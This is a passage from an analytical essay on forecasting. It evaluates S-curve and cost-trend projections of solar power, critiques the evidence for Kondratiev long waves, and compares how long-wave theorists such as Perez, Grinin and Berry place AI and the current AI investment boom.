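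Solar power is a prominent case of forecasters expecting too little growth. Wagenvoort cites a series of studies which found that projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have systematically underestimated solar installation and overestimated future costs. These projections are scenarios built on assumptions about policy and the wider energy system, so their record doesn't directly test S-curve fitting. But like S-curves fitted early in a technology's growth, they show growth slowing well before it actually does.

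Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario has solar power's growth slowing immediately. In it, solar capacity rises from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 5.5 in 2030 and 24.2 in 2050, which is growth of about 16.5% a year until 2030 and less than 8% a year after that. Over the past half-century, the energy supplied by solar panels has grown by an average of 37% a year. The IEA drew up the scenario to show what reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require, so faster growth wouldn't count as a forecasting error.

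Methods based on cost trends avoid having to estimate a ceiling. Under Moore's and Wright's laws, which Nagy, Farmer, Lafond and their colleagues tested on dozens of technologies, costs fall by a steady percentage with no floor. The forecaster needs only the average rate of decline and a realistic range around it. Farmer and Lafond get the range by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift.

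Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². Later years don't undo the shock, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the model starts next year from the higher price. After τ years, the τ independent shocks have a total variance of τσ².

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of m past yearly changes, which has a variance of σ²/m. Any error in this estimate recurs every year, so after τ years it adds τ²σ²/m to the variance of the forecast error. This gives the τ²/m term in the earlier formula, while the τ term comes from random variation in the yearly changes. When the horizon is much shorter than the record, the τ term dominates and the forecast range widens roughly with the square root of time. At horizons much longer than the record, the τ²/m term dominates and the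 range widens in proportion to time.

Wagenvoort applies a version of this formula to the quantity of solar energy instead of its cost, and lets part of each shock carry over into the next year. With the values in the thesis and about 49 yearly changes, the 95% range extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction after one year, 5 after ten years and 21 after 26 years. The central forecast for 2050 is about 7,800 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). The world now uses about 80 petawatt-hours a year of useful energy from all sources, meaning the energy left after conversion losses. Even the bottom of this wide range, about 370 petawatt-hours, is more than four times that total.

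The widening range allows for random shocks and for error in the estimated average growth rate, but not for a lasting change in that rate. This matters less for costs, since a price can halve many times without reaching zero. But a forecast of how much solar power the world will use by 2050 needs a ceiling.

### Borrowing a ceiling from completed histories

If a technology's own data can't determine its ceiling, a forecaster can look at how far other technologies grew after a similar start. Glavackij and colleagues tried something like this by training a neural network on many fields of research at once. On young fields left out of the training data, the network's mean error was 43%, compared with 60% for ARIMA.

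Wagenvoort's thesis applies the idea to the spread of technologies, in a chapter written with Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer. They collected 1,362 data series and narrowed them down to 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. To these they fitted the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, on which the percentage growth rate at any moment is

k · (1 − (x/L)^β)

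With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. They found that β = 2/3 worked well for the whole collection, and with that value growth begins to slow earlier. When a technology has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 5% on a logistic curve and by 14% with β = 2/3. The curve is steepest at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and it approaches the ceiling more gradually.

The researchers rescaled all 120 histories to the same ceiling, growth rate and date, and found that one curve explained 93% of the variation. They take this as evidence that technologies spread in much the same way. But this result is in-sample, and they had fitted the ceiling, rate and date separately for each technology, so some resemblance was bound to appear.

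The forecasts are a harder test. The researchers start with broad ranges of plausible ceilings, growth rates and noise levels, based on the whole collection. A program tries many combinations, gives more weight to those that fit the new technology's data so far well, and simulates the future under each. Together, the simulations give a probability for every outcome.

They checked the method with hindcasts from earlier points in the 120 histories. Only 68 technologies had enough early data for a forecast from the point where they had reached 5% of their ceiling. Wagenvoort says those forecasts were typically within a factor of two, but the average of the median errors in the thesis is 0.90 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.5. The logistic curve, with the same pooled method, did a little worse, with an error factor of about 2.9. Forecasts from 25% of the ceiling were typically off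 by a factor of 1.75, and those from 50% by a factor of 1.4.

The first set of probability ranges was too narrow, especially at the top, so the researchers widened them by an amount estimated from the same 120 histories. For forecasts from 5%, this reduced the largest gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14. The gap was almost the same when they left out each technology in turn while setting the width. The thesis's description of the ranges as "well-calibrated" is fair by the standards of long-range forecasting, but a gap of 14 points is not small.

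The forecasts would be imprecise even if the ceiling were known. In another test, Wagenvoort fixed each technology's ceiling at the value estimated from its full history and forecast only when adoption would reach half of it. Fits to data from before adoption reached 2.5% of the ceiling gave dates that were typically eight years too late. With data up to 10%, the dates were typically less than two years late, but the 90% ranges contained the right date only 45% of the time, or 76% after they were widened. Marchetti was likewise sure of the ceiling but not of the rate.

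The thesis also tests the method on several energy sources chosen to make it fail. Using data up to 1974, the method gave a median forecast of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear energy in 2024. The actual figure was about 2,500, near the lower end of the 95% range but inside it. No smooth curve fitted in 1974 could have predicted the accidents and regulations that followed, but this forecast gave a range, which Marchetti's curve for nuclear power did not, and the range was wide enough to include the outcome.

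Forecasts for gas and hydropower failed for a different reason. Thirty-year forecasts with a fixed ceiling came out too low, even after widening, because total energy demand kept growing and the ceiling rose with it. When Wagenvoort let the ceiling grow by 2% a year, the median forecasts were close to the actual figures. But the 2% comes from the historical record, including the years being forecast, so a forecaster thirty years ago would have had to guess it.

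### What pooling adds to the solar forecast

Solar power is not among the 120 technologies, because its growth is nowhere near finished. That growth has been so close to exponential that, as Wagenvoort acknowledges, the data show no sign of saturation, and the finite ceiling in the forecast comes from experience with other technologies. The forecast puts solar output in 2024 at 2.2% of its eventual ceiling (median), with a 90% range of 0.3% to 14%, so the range for the ceiling is 7 to about 330 times the 2024 level. The lower limit on the ceiling is firmer than the upper one, because growth would already have slowed if the ceiling were low, while the data can't rule out a very high one.

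For 2050, the median forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. The typical IPCC scenario has 7.7 petawatt-hours. Wind power's growth shows signs of slowing, so its range is much narrower, from 4 to 17 petawatt-hours, with a median of 5.

Wagenvoort tested how much the solar result depends on the starting assumptions by using a sceptic's expectation that the ceiling is only a few times present output. The median for 2050 fell from 80 to 63 petawatt-hours, so the data outweigh most, but not all, of the sceptic's assumption. A similar test from 2010 worked reasonably well for solar power, although output in the following years was consistently in the upper part of the forecast range and in 2024 was only just inside the 95% limit.

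The choice of what to plot makes more difference. Wagenvoort forecasts that solar power will supply about 16 times as much energy as wind in 2050 when the curves are fitted to the quantity of energy, and just over 5 times as much when they are fitted to each source's share of the world total. Wagenvoort attributes the difference to growing demand, but the two ratios should be about the same whatever the demand, because in any given year both sources are shares of the same total. The same method can therefore give very different forecasts when applied to different series, and the stated ranges for either series don't include this uncertainty.

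Pooling also needs many completed histories, because an unfinished one can't show where growth stops. Wagenvoort could use fewer than a tenth of the series collected, and only about half of the 120 technologies could be used to test a forecast from 5%. The collection should also include technologies that stalled early, but it consists of those successful enough for someone to have recorded their spread, so its ranges may be too optimistic for a new technology that could still fail.

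The histories must also measure the same kind of thing as the forecast. Wagenvoort suggests that the method could work for any technology, including different methods of AI, but all 120 histories record how widely people adopted or built something. They could help forecast how many firms will use AI, but not the ceiling of a benchmark score, which measures performance.

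## Long-wave forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s

World economic growth slowed sharply after 1973. Several forecasters interpreted the slowdown as the downswing of a fourth Kondratiev wave and estimated when the next upswing would begin. Their forecasts depended on the earlier waves being real and their causes still operating.

### How Kondratiev found the waves

Kondratiev directed a Moscow institute that studied business conditions. He proposed the long waves in a book of 1922 and published the statistical case in 1925. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kondratieff, N. D*, he always called them a hypothesis. His data ran from the 1780s to the 1920s and came mainly from Britain, France and the United States. They covered wholesale prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade, and the output of coal, pig iron and lead. He proceeded roughly as follows:

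1. He left the price series without a trend correction, because prices had swung up and down without growing steadily.
2. Trade and output had grown enormously, so he divided them by population where he could and fitted a smooth trend curve to the result.
3. He calculated how far each year lay above or below the trend.
4. He replaced each deviation with a nine-year moving average, the mean of that year, the four before it and the four after.
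5. He compared the turning points across series and dated the waves.

The nine-year moving average was meant to remove ordinary business cycles, which last about 7 to 11 years. It eliminates a nine-year cycle and shrinks a cycle of 7 or 11 years to about a fifth of its height, but preserves 95% of the height of a fifty-year wave.

Kondratiev found two and a half waves. The table gives his dates, followed by those of later writers, all as collected in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010). The dates are ranges because different series turned in different years.

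| Wave | Upswing begins | Peak | Downswing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1790 | 1810–17 | 1844–51 |
| 2 | 1844–51 | 1870–75 | 1890–96 |
| 3 | 1890–96 | 1914–20 | 1939–50 (later writers) |
| 4 (later writers) | 1939–50 | 1968–74 | 1984–91 |
| 5 (later writers) | 1984–91 | 2008–10, tentatively | |

According to Day's *The Theory of Long Waves*, Kondratiev dated the start of the third downswing to 1920 and predicted long depressions and brief recoveries in the coming years. This prediction fitted the 1930s very well but not the 1920s. Korotayev and Tsirel's figures show that world output grew unusually fast in the middle of the 1920s, and some later writers moved the turning point to 1929.

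### Why there might be a wave

Kondratiev thought the waves came mainly from investment in long-lived capital such as railways and canals. He also noticed that many important inventions appeared during downswings but came into wide use only in the next upswing.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed long waves to innovation. In *Business Cycles* (1939), he argued that a few entrepreneurs break into a new field, and their profits attract imitators. Borrowing and investment surge. As output grows, competition drives profits down, old firms close, and the economy slows until another cluster of innovations appears. He tied the first three waves to the factories of the industrial revolution, to railways, and to electricity, chemicals and motor cars. His argument explains why innovations come in groups, but not why the groups should be fifty years apart.

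In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch argued that depressions trigger the innovations that end them. In good times, he said, firms make small improvements to products that already sell. Eventually these markets fill up and further improvements bring in little, a condition he called a technological stalemate. Because basic innovations (those that create new industries) are risky, he thought firms attempt them only when a depression has made their existing business unprofitable.

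Mensch supported the claim with dated lists of inventions and innovations, partly reprinted in Marchetti's *Society as a Learning System* (1980). Of the 41 innovations reprinted there for the most recent cluster, 7 date from the 1920s, 20 from the 1930s and 8 from the 1940s. These counts appear to support Mensch's claim, but the dates depend heavily on judgement. For the locomotive, Mensch's chronology has eleven steps, from Watt's low-pressure steam engine in 1769 to the opening of the Stockton and Darlington railway in 1825. He chose 1769 as the date of invention and 1824, when Stephenson built a locomotive factory, as the date of innovation. Someone else could reasonably have chosen 1813, when a locomotive ran on rails.

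Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that long waves arise because the makers of machines also need machines, so innovations aren't needed to start one. An industry with 1,000 machines that last twenty years replaces 50 a year. If it wants 100 more within two years, its orders double to 100 a year and then drop to 55. To meet the extra orders, the machine makers have to expand, and they order equipment from one another, which raises demand further. By the time they catch up, they have far more capacity than replacement orders can support. They stop investing, and the surplus takes many years to wear out. Forrester and his colleagues found that a computer model of the American economy with these links produced a wave of about fifty years.

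Whether growth is slow in a particular decade can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three allow for long slumps. Mensch's theory also requires new industries to start during the slump, and Forrester's requires an excess of physical capital before it.

### The forecasts and what happened

In 1964, during the post-war boom, the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel predicted that the boom would end in about five years. It lasted until 1973, so his forecast was several years too early, but simply extrapolating the fast growth would have been much less accurate.

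In the second half of the 1970s, Forrester argued that the rich economies had reached the top of a long wave, with too much capital, and faced a downturn in the 1980s that could resemble the 1930s. He was right about the direction. According to Korotayev and Tsirel, the world economy grew by an average of 4.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and 3.1% from 1974 to 1991. But growth had already slowed when Forrester wrote, so a naive forecast that current conditions would continue would also have been right. His forecast differed from the naive one by warning of a possible depression, which did not happen. World growth in the 1974 to 1991 downswing was about twice as fast as in the previous downswing, from 1914 to 1946, and even faster than in the upswing of 1895 to 1913.

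The slump also had other plausible causes. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, Western Europe and Japan had largely finished catching up with American technology, and central banks raised interest rates steeply around 1980 to stop inflation. Inflation was also a problem for the theory, because Kondratiev's clearest waves were in prices, which fell during downswings but rose quickly in the 1970s.

Mensch expected the next surge of basic innovations in the decade around 1989. The personal computer, the mobile phone and the commercial internet all spread in or near that decade, but his theory concerns when industries begin, and the computer industry began during the boom. Companies were selling computers in the early 1950s, and Intel put a microprocessor on sale in 1971, two years before the slump. The part of Mensch's list that Marchetti prints leaves out the computer and dates the transistor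 to 1950. A supporter could call the personal computer a separate basic innovation and date it to the mid-1970s, which would suit the theory better. Mensch's definition doesn't settle whether the personal computer counts as one, so the same history can be used for or against the forecast.

Marchetti was more specific. He and Nakicenovic had found that a logistic model couldn't predict when a new energy source would appear, and Marchetti hoped that innovation waves could. For each of Mensch's three clusters, he fitted one S-curve to the cumulative share of inventions and another to that of innovations. He then extended the pattern.

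| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Forecast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |
| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years for inventions to go from 10% to 90% | 120 | 85 | 55 | 38 |
| Years for innovations to go from 10% to 90% | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |

The midpoints of the innovation curves were about 55 years apart, so he added 55 years to 1937 and got 1992. Each curve was also steeper than the last by a factor of about 1.42, so he divided 23 years by 1.42 and got 16. He therefore forecast that 80 per cent of the new innovations would arrive between 1984 and 2000. He expected the recession to end in 1984 and the world economy to "ride the wave again" in "a powerful 16-year dash", with about 100 new industries by the end of the century.

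Some of these forecasts came true. Recovery from the recession was under way by 1984, and Marchetti's list of likely fields included information technology and genetic engineering. He also noticed that energy prices had spiked near the middle of each wave, and correctly predicted that oil would soon become much cheaper in real terms. The price collapsed in 1986. But he also expected nuclear power stations to make synthetic fuels and chemicals, and aircraft and cars to run on hydrogen, and none of these had become a sizeable industry by 2000. The dash in economic growth was modest, with world growth averaging 3.4% a year from 1984 to 2007, well below the post-war boom. The forecast of 100 industries can't be scored without an agreed list. Marchetti himself counted the innovations in use by 1984 and multiplied by ten.

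He extended the waves into the twenty-first century and wrote that "posterity may have fun in cross-checking it". He forecast that the next new energy source would arrive around 2025. He thought a successful fusion programme could supply about 1% of the market at that point, but fusion supplied none of the world's energy in 2025.

The close fit of the three historical waves is weak evidence that innovations come in waves, although Marchetti thought it supported the forecast. He fitted each curve to a batch of innovations that Mensch had already separated from the rest, and the cumulative share of any batch rises from zero to 100%. Even if the innovations in a batch were spread evenly over time, their cumulative share would stay within about 5 percentage points of a logistic curve between 10% and 90%. In the first batch, which has 21 innovations, 5 points is about one innovation. The batches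 also overlap, since the first includes the deep-sea cable of 1866 and the second includes the plaster cast of 1852.

### Cycles from random numbers

Many economists doubted that long waves existed. Paul Samuelson reportedly called them "science fiction".

One reason for doubt came from Kondratiev's institute. In 1927 his colleague Eugen Slutsky took digits from the winning numbers of a government lottery and added them ten at a time, moving along one digit each time. The sums rose and fell in smooth waves, and a stretch of them closely resembled an index of British business activity in the nineteenth century. The waves appear because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits and so can't differ by much. A moving average has the same effect, so a wave in smoothed data may not exist in the original data.

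Slutsky's result alone doesn't explain away Kondratiev's waves. A nine-year average of random yearly numbers produces swings of about 13 years, which are much shorter than Kondratiev's. Longer swings require shocks that accumulate, as in the random walk that Farmer and Lafond use to model costs. If output behaves this way, it can stay above or below any trend for decades.

Removing the trend can then make these wanderings look regular. Korotayev and Tsirel quote the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who complained that Kondratiev's trend curves were elaborate, often cubic, and had no clear economic meaning. A cubic curve fitted by least squares always leaves deviations that change sign at least four times, whatever the data. Four changes divide 135 years into five stretches averaging 27 years, and one stretch above the trend plus one below makes a wave of about 54 years. The stretches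 needn't be equally long, and many of Kondratiev's output series were shorter than 135 years, so this doesn't prove that his method created the waves. But it does mean that he could have found a similar pattern in data that contained no waves.

This objection doesn't apply to the price series, because Kondratiev didn't remove a trend from them. Many later researchers have confirmed long swings in prices before the Second World War, though some attribute them to the inflation that major wars caused. The pattern disappeared from prices after 1945, so defenders of the theory have had to look for it in output.

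### Tests on output

In the 1980s the economic historian Solomos Solomou tested for long waves by comparing average growth rates between successive peaks of the business cycle, in several large economies and in the world as a whole. This method did not use moving averages or curved trends. If Kondratiev was right, periods of fast and slow growth, each lasting a few decades, should have alternated regularly. Solomou found no such alternation before the First World War, only shorter, irregular swings of about twenty years. He also found no regular long wave in lists of innovations, including Mensch's.

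Other researchers have used spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. In 1992 the German economist Rainer Metz reported long waves in European and world output, but he later withdrew the finding. Several teams found no long waves in national data.

Korotayev and Tsirel got a more favourable result from estimates of yearly world growth between 1871 and 2007. Their first analysis, of the unadjusted data, showed a wave of 52 to 53 years that accounted for only about 5% of the variation and was statistically insignificant. It was still insignificant after they smoothed out the two world wars. They then replaced every value from 1914 to 1946 with a constant, and the wave became much more prominent, with a significance level of 6 to 7%. If there were no long wave, a peak at least as high would occur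 by chance 6 or 7 times in 100. They also noticed a cycle of about 17 years, a third of the length of the long wave, and treated the two as parts of a single pattern. Together the two cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation and had a significance level of 4 to 5%, just inside the usual 5% limit.

Korotayev and Tsirel concluded that they had "some grounds" to say the test supported Kondratiev waves. Even this cautious conclusion is probably too strong. A 5% significance level has its usual meaning only if the researcher chose the test beforehand. They had good reasons to worry about the war years, but they chose the later corrections after seeing the earlier results, and the wave passed the test only after the last correction. The 33 years they blanked out also include the Great Depression, the worst slump in the record and the one that long-wave theories most need to explain.

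The 17-year cycle is also doubtful. It falls in the range of Kuznets swings, which last roughly 15 to 25 years. Kufenko, an economist at the University of Hohenheim, applied a stricter test that allows for the many cycle lengths a spectral analysis examines at once. Shorter business cycles passed, but cycles in the Kuznets range did not, and Kufenko considers them likely spurious.

A different technique still requires the analyst to make choices. Wavelets, which can follow a cycle whose length drifts over time, have given a similar pattern for world output. But *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* acknowledges that isolating any cycle in economic data relies on "a number of specific ad hoc assumptions".

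### Why four waves are too few

Korotayev and Tsirel analysed 137 years, long enough for fewer than three waves of 52 years. Their correction left 104 years, or exactly two waves. Their simplest evidence is a comparison of average world growth in each phase.

| Phase | Years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upswing (end) | 1871–1875 | 2.1% |
| Downswing | 1876–1894 | 1.7% |
| Upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.6% |
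| Downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.5% |
| Upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.8% |
| Downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.1% |
| Upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.5% |

Growth was faster in every upswing than in the downswings next to it. In random order, the seven growth rates would alternate this way about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record over more than a century is only borderline evidence. The evidence is weaker still because scholars chose many of the dates after looking at when economies grew quickly and slowly. Korotayev and Tsirel show that the pattern also holds with a second set of dates, but that set comes from the same literature.

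Earlier data doesn't help much. The world output estimates they used include only one year, 1820, between 1700 and 1870. National price records go back to the 1780s, but they cover only about four waves, and the most recent ones don't appear in prices.

Even if the waves are real, there have been too few of them for useful forecasts. If each peak is placed at the middle of its range in the table of waves, the peaks fall in about 1813, 1872, 1917, 1971 and 2009, roughly 59, 45, 54 and 38 years apart. The average interval is 49 years, which would put the next peak in 2058. But with only four intervals that vary this much, a standard 95% range for the next peak runs from about 2024 to 2091, assuming that the past peaks are correctly dated and the intervals have no trend.

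Korotayev and Tsirel's own forecast shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. They extrapolated their wave and found that the next upswing would start in 2011 or 2012 and peak between 2018 and 2020. But they also thought that the 2008 financial crisis might mark the start of a long downswing, and said they couldn't yet tell which was right. World output then shrank by about 3% in 2020 because of the pandemic, which no theory of innovation or investment could have predicted. A supporter could treat the pandemic as an interruption of the upswing or as part of the downswing. Korotayev and Tsirel make a similar adjustment for the First World War. They date the third upswing from 1895 to 1929, then subtract eight of those 34 years for the war and its effects, which leaves 26 years, exactly half of a 52-year wave.

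Their later work also makes the cause less clear. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina conclude in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* (2020) that developing countries now generate the wave in world growth, which the most advanced economies generated in the past. Developing countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. If their growth now produces the wave, a cluster of basic innovations in the leading economies is no longer an obvious explanation for it.

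### Waves without a fixed length

Many defenders of long waves see them as historical processes rather than a regular cycle. A chapter published by BBVA OpenMind argues that understanding modern economies requires studying these waves, which it describes as involving technology, institutions, cultural values and social relations. On this view, a new group of technologies spreads slowly because laws, skills and habits still suit the old ones, and growth speeds up once they have adjusted. Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions belongs to this tradition. Adjustment could take thirty years in one case and seventy in another, so the lack of a 52-year peak in a spectrum isn't evidence against it. These defenders also wouldn't exclude wars and depressions as noise, since such events can change the institutions they are studying.

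This is a reasonable reply to Solomou and Slutsky, and economies almost certainly took decades to reorganise around railways or electricity. But accepting it means giving up much of what Kondratiev claimed. Leon Trotsky had objected in 1923 that long swings in capitalism had no regular rhythm because they depended on outside events such as wars, revolutions and the opening of new territories.

The concession also removes the basis for the dated forecasts. Marchetti could name 1984 only because he assumed that the waves were about 55 years apart. Without a fixed interval, a forecaster has to identify the current phase from its technologies and institutions and then judge how long it will last. Forecasters can't make that judgement from two centuries of growth rates.

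## Where long-wave theorists place AI

Long-wave theorists disagree about whether AI belongs to the wave that began with computers or to the next one, and about when the next one starts.

### AI as a late part of the computing revolution

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of innovation, counts five technological revolutions since the eighteenth century. A striking innovation opens each of them: Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. She began in the Kondratiev tradition but moved away from it. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, points to the 1920s, a supposed downswing in which most of the technologies behind the post-war boom were already spreading. Instead of economic growth, she now follows how far a revolution's technologies have spread, and she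 finds the same sequence each time:

1. In the installation period, investors pay for experiments with the new technologies, old industries shrink, and speculation grows into a bubble.
2. At the turning point the bubble bursts. The recession that follows has lasted anywhere from two to thirteen years.
3. In the deployment period, governments rewrite the rules, the technologies reach the rest of the economy, and more people share the gains. Perez calls this a golden age. It ends when the technologies have little left to offer.

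Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who has long followed Perez's work, estimates that installation and deployment each last 20 to 30 years. Perez herself thinks that surges follow the same type of process but vary in their timing, and those she identifies have lasted from under 40 years to over 60.

Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution. By her definition, a revolution needs a cluster of closely linked technologies, generally with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she sees it as a possible "third leap" within the revolution that began in 1971. She compares AI mainly to plastics, which arrived in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics soon entered every industry, displaced many skills and destroyed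 the economies of several countries that exported natural materials, but they extended a revolution that Ford had already begun.

AI's dependence on computers doesn't settle whether it is part of the computer revolution or a new one. Computers depend on electricity at least as much as AI depends on computers, and Perez still counts computers as a new revolution. She also describes technologies, such as steel, that appeared in one revolution and became central to the next. She says AI could likewise help prepare a sixth revolution, perhaps together with biotechnology and new materials.

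Perez's more recent criteria for a revolution are easier to apply. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she says that a revolution raises productivity across the economy, involves fields of knowledge that reinforce one another, and provides a new infrastructure. AI could plausibly meet the first two criteria. Whether it meets the third depends on whether data centres are a new infrastructure, as railways were, or an extension of the internet, and her criteria don't settle that. Perez herself calls AI "the latest addition" to the information revolution. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) suggests that AI may instead be a distinct general purpose technology, potentially as transformative as steam or electricity. Such a technology has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy.

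The computing revolution has also only partly followed Perez's timetable. An installation period of 20 to 30 years put the turning point between 1991 and 2001. The dot-com crash of 2000 fell within that range, but no golden age followed. In 2015 she listed the 2008 financial crisis as another crash of the same revolution and gave the end of the slump as "20??". In October 2025 she told Lebdioui that installation and the turning point had both lasted longer than in any previous revolution.

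The comparison with plastics implies an even longer timetable. If the AI boom that began in late 2022 is the midpoint of a revolution that began in 1971, the revolution will last about a century. The longest gap between the starts of her earlier revolutions was 63 years. A century is possible, since Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã, two of the scholars she builds on, allow more than that for a revolution to spread fully. But if a phase can last twice as long as usual, identifying the current phase doesn't help much in predicting when it will end.

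### A sixth wave led by medicine

In *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2016) fit Kondratiev waves into a much longer history of three great changes in how people produce things: the agrarian, industrial and cybernetic revolutions. Each revolution has an innovative opening phase, a middle phase in which the innovations spread, and an innovative final phase. The cybernetic revolution opened in the 1950s and has been in its middle phase since the 1990s. They expect its final phase to begin in the 2030s or 2040s and last until the 2060s or 2070s. They think the sixth Kondratiev wave will begin in the 2020s or 2030s, merge with that final phase, and be stronger than the fifth.

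Grinin and colleagues support these dates by claiming that the phases keep the same relative lengths in every epoch. According to their table, the second phase lasted 80% as long as the first among hunter-gatherers, 85% in the agrarian epoch and 76% in the industrial one. They date the first phase of the present epoch from 1955 to between 1995 and 2000. The same proportions would give a second phase of about 31 to 38 years, ending between 2026 and 2038, and they put the end between 2030 and 2040. But the hunter-gatherer phases start 40,000 years ago, and their dates are mostly rounded to the nearest thousand years, which is too imprecise to support a forecast accurate to a decade.

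Grinin and colleagues expect medicine to lead because populations are ageing. People will live longer while the working-age share of the population shrinks, so governments will want older people to stay fit for work and will need cheaper ways to care for the sick. They expect a breakthrough in medicine to draw in 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technology. Their list does not name AI. In another version of the argument, *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev mention a rival list of AI, genomics, robotics and nanotechnology, but prefer their own. However, they also expect the final phase to bring "self-regulating systems" that work with little or no human intervention, which is a fair description of AI agents.

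### A cluster of innovations after 2036

The geographer Brian Berry measures the long wave mainly in prices and draws it as a 24-hour clock that takes 55.8 years to go round once. In *The Surprise that Transforms*, Berry and Elliott (2016) start the current wave at midnight, in the depression of 2007–2011. They expect prices to rise for about a quarter of a century until midday, around 2036, when stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy) sets in. They then expect inflation to fall for the next quarter-century. On this clock, 2026 is at roughly seven in the morning, about ten years before the expected stagflation.

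In their account, a cluster of innovations follows each price peak within a decade. They date the earlier clusters to 1817–25, 1866–78, 1921–29 and the 1980s, so the next is due between about 2036 and 2046. They expect it to include AI and robotics, new sources of energy, virtual reality, blockchains and the groundwork for settling space.

The past clusters began 49, 55 and about 60 years apart. That spacing alone would allow the next to begin at any time between 2030 and 2041. What belongs in a cluster is even less certain. Berry and Elliott's list for the 1980s includes the microprocessor (1971) and Wikipedia (2001). Since that list spans thirty years, they could assign today's AI to the 2040s cluster whatever happens in between. They admit that long-range prediction of technology is impossible, but they also predicted that China would have a permanent base on the Moon within a decade,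 and it has none.

### How far the dates disagree

| | Fifth wave begins | Sixth wave begins | Phase in 2026 | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | 1971 | no date | unusually long turning point | late part of the fifth |
| Grinin and colleagues | early 1980s | 2020s or 2030s | end of the fifth or start of the sixth | within a sixth wave that medicine leads |
| Berry and Elliott | 2007–2011 | about 2063–2067 | prices rising | cluster after the 2036 peak |

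Berry and Elliott count four earlier industrial waves, so the current one is their fifth. They date the sixth simply by adding another 55.8 years. Starting dates for the fifth wave differ by up to 40 years, most of a wave's length, and "the sixth wave" could begin this decade or in the 2060s.

In *The green transformation as a new direction for techno-economic development*, Lema and Perez (2024) report that John Mathews instead sees green technologies, with hydrogen at the centre, as a sixth paradigm that is replacing computing. They reject this view because green technologies don't reinforce one another as digital ones do. For example, progress in mobile phones helps computers, but progress in wind turbines does little for heat pumps.

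For the mid-2030s, Grinin and colleagues expect either the upswing of an especially strong wave or the start of one, while Berry and Elliott expect stagflation. An investor using long waves to plan for 2036 would have to choose between these forecasts.

### The AI boom as a test

The investment boom looks much like Perez's installation period. In August 2025 a Financial Times column, published in The Irish Times as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), put data-centre spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over 2025 and 2026. The Spectator Australia cites a Reuters estimate of $1 trillion over the same two years for the five largest data-centre companies. It adds that these commitments are outpacing the companies' earnings, and that Morgan Stanley expects AI companies to sell $570 billion of bonds in one year to help pay for them.

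Use has also grown quickly, but profits from it have not. By August 2025, less than three years after its launch, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. But the same column cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report in which 95% of the companies surveyed were getting no return on their investments in generative AI. These figures measure different things. People can try a chatbot in minutes, but a company may have to reorganise its work before it profits from the technology.

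Carlota Perez told the columnist that she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash". *In the press*, a page on her website, also quotes her in August 2025 as saying that today's experience "is no different" from earlier cycles. A golden age without a crash would therefore count against her theory. A crash would be weaker evidence for it, because many people who don't use the theory also expect one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund have voiced alarm about an AI bubble, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that there is one.

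A crash also wouldn't show whether AI belongs to the computing revolution or begins a new one, because Perez's sequence includes a crash either way. The timing of the recovery would be more informative. If AI is a late part of the computing revolution, broad prosperity could follow within a few years. If a sixth revolution began in late 2022, 20 to 30 years of installation would delay deployment until the 2040s or early 2050s. Broad gains by the mid-2030s would thus support Perez's view that AI belongs to the computing revolution. Their absence would be harder to interpret, because she makes every golden age depend on government policy and could blame government inaction.

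The AI boom is harder to reconcile with the forecast by Grinin and colleagues. They expected little radical innovation before the 2030s, because poorer countries and political institutions first had to catch up. Yet in two years investors have put about a trillion dollars into AI, which their forecast doesn't have leading the wave. Grinin and colleagues could reply that AI is an early sign of the self-regulating systems they predicted, or that its largest effects will be in medicine. The second reply would fail if AI spread through offices, software and factories in the 2030s, with hospitals as just one of many users, because medicine would then not have led the wave.

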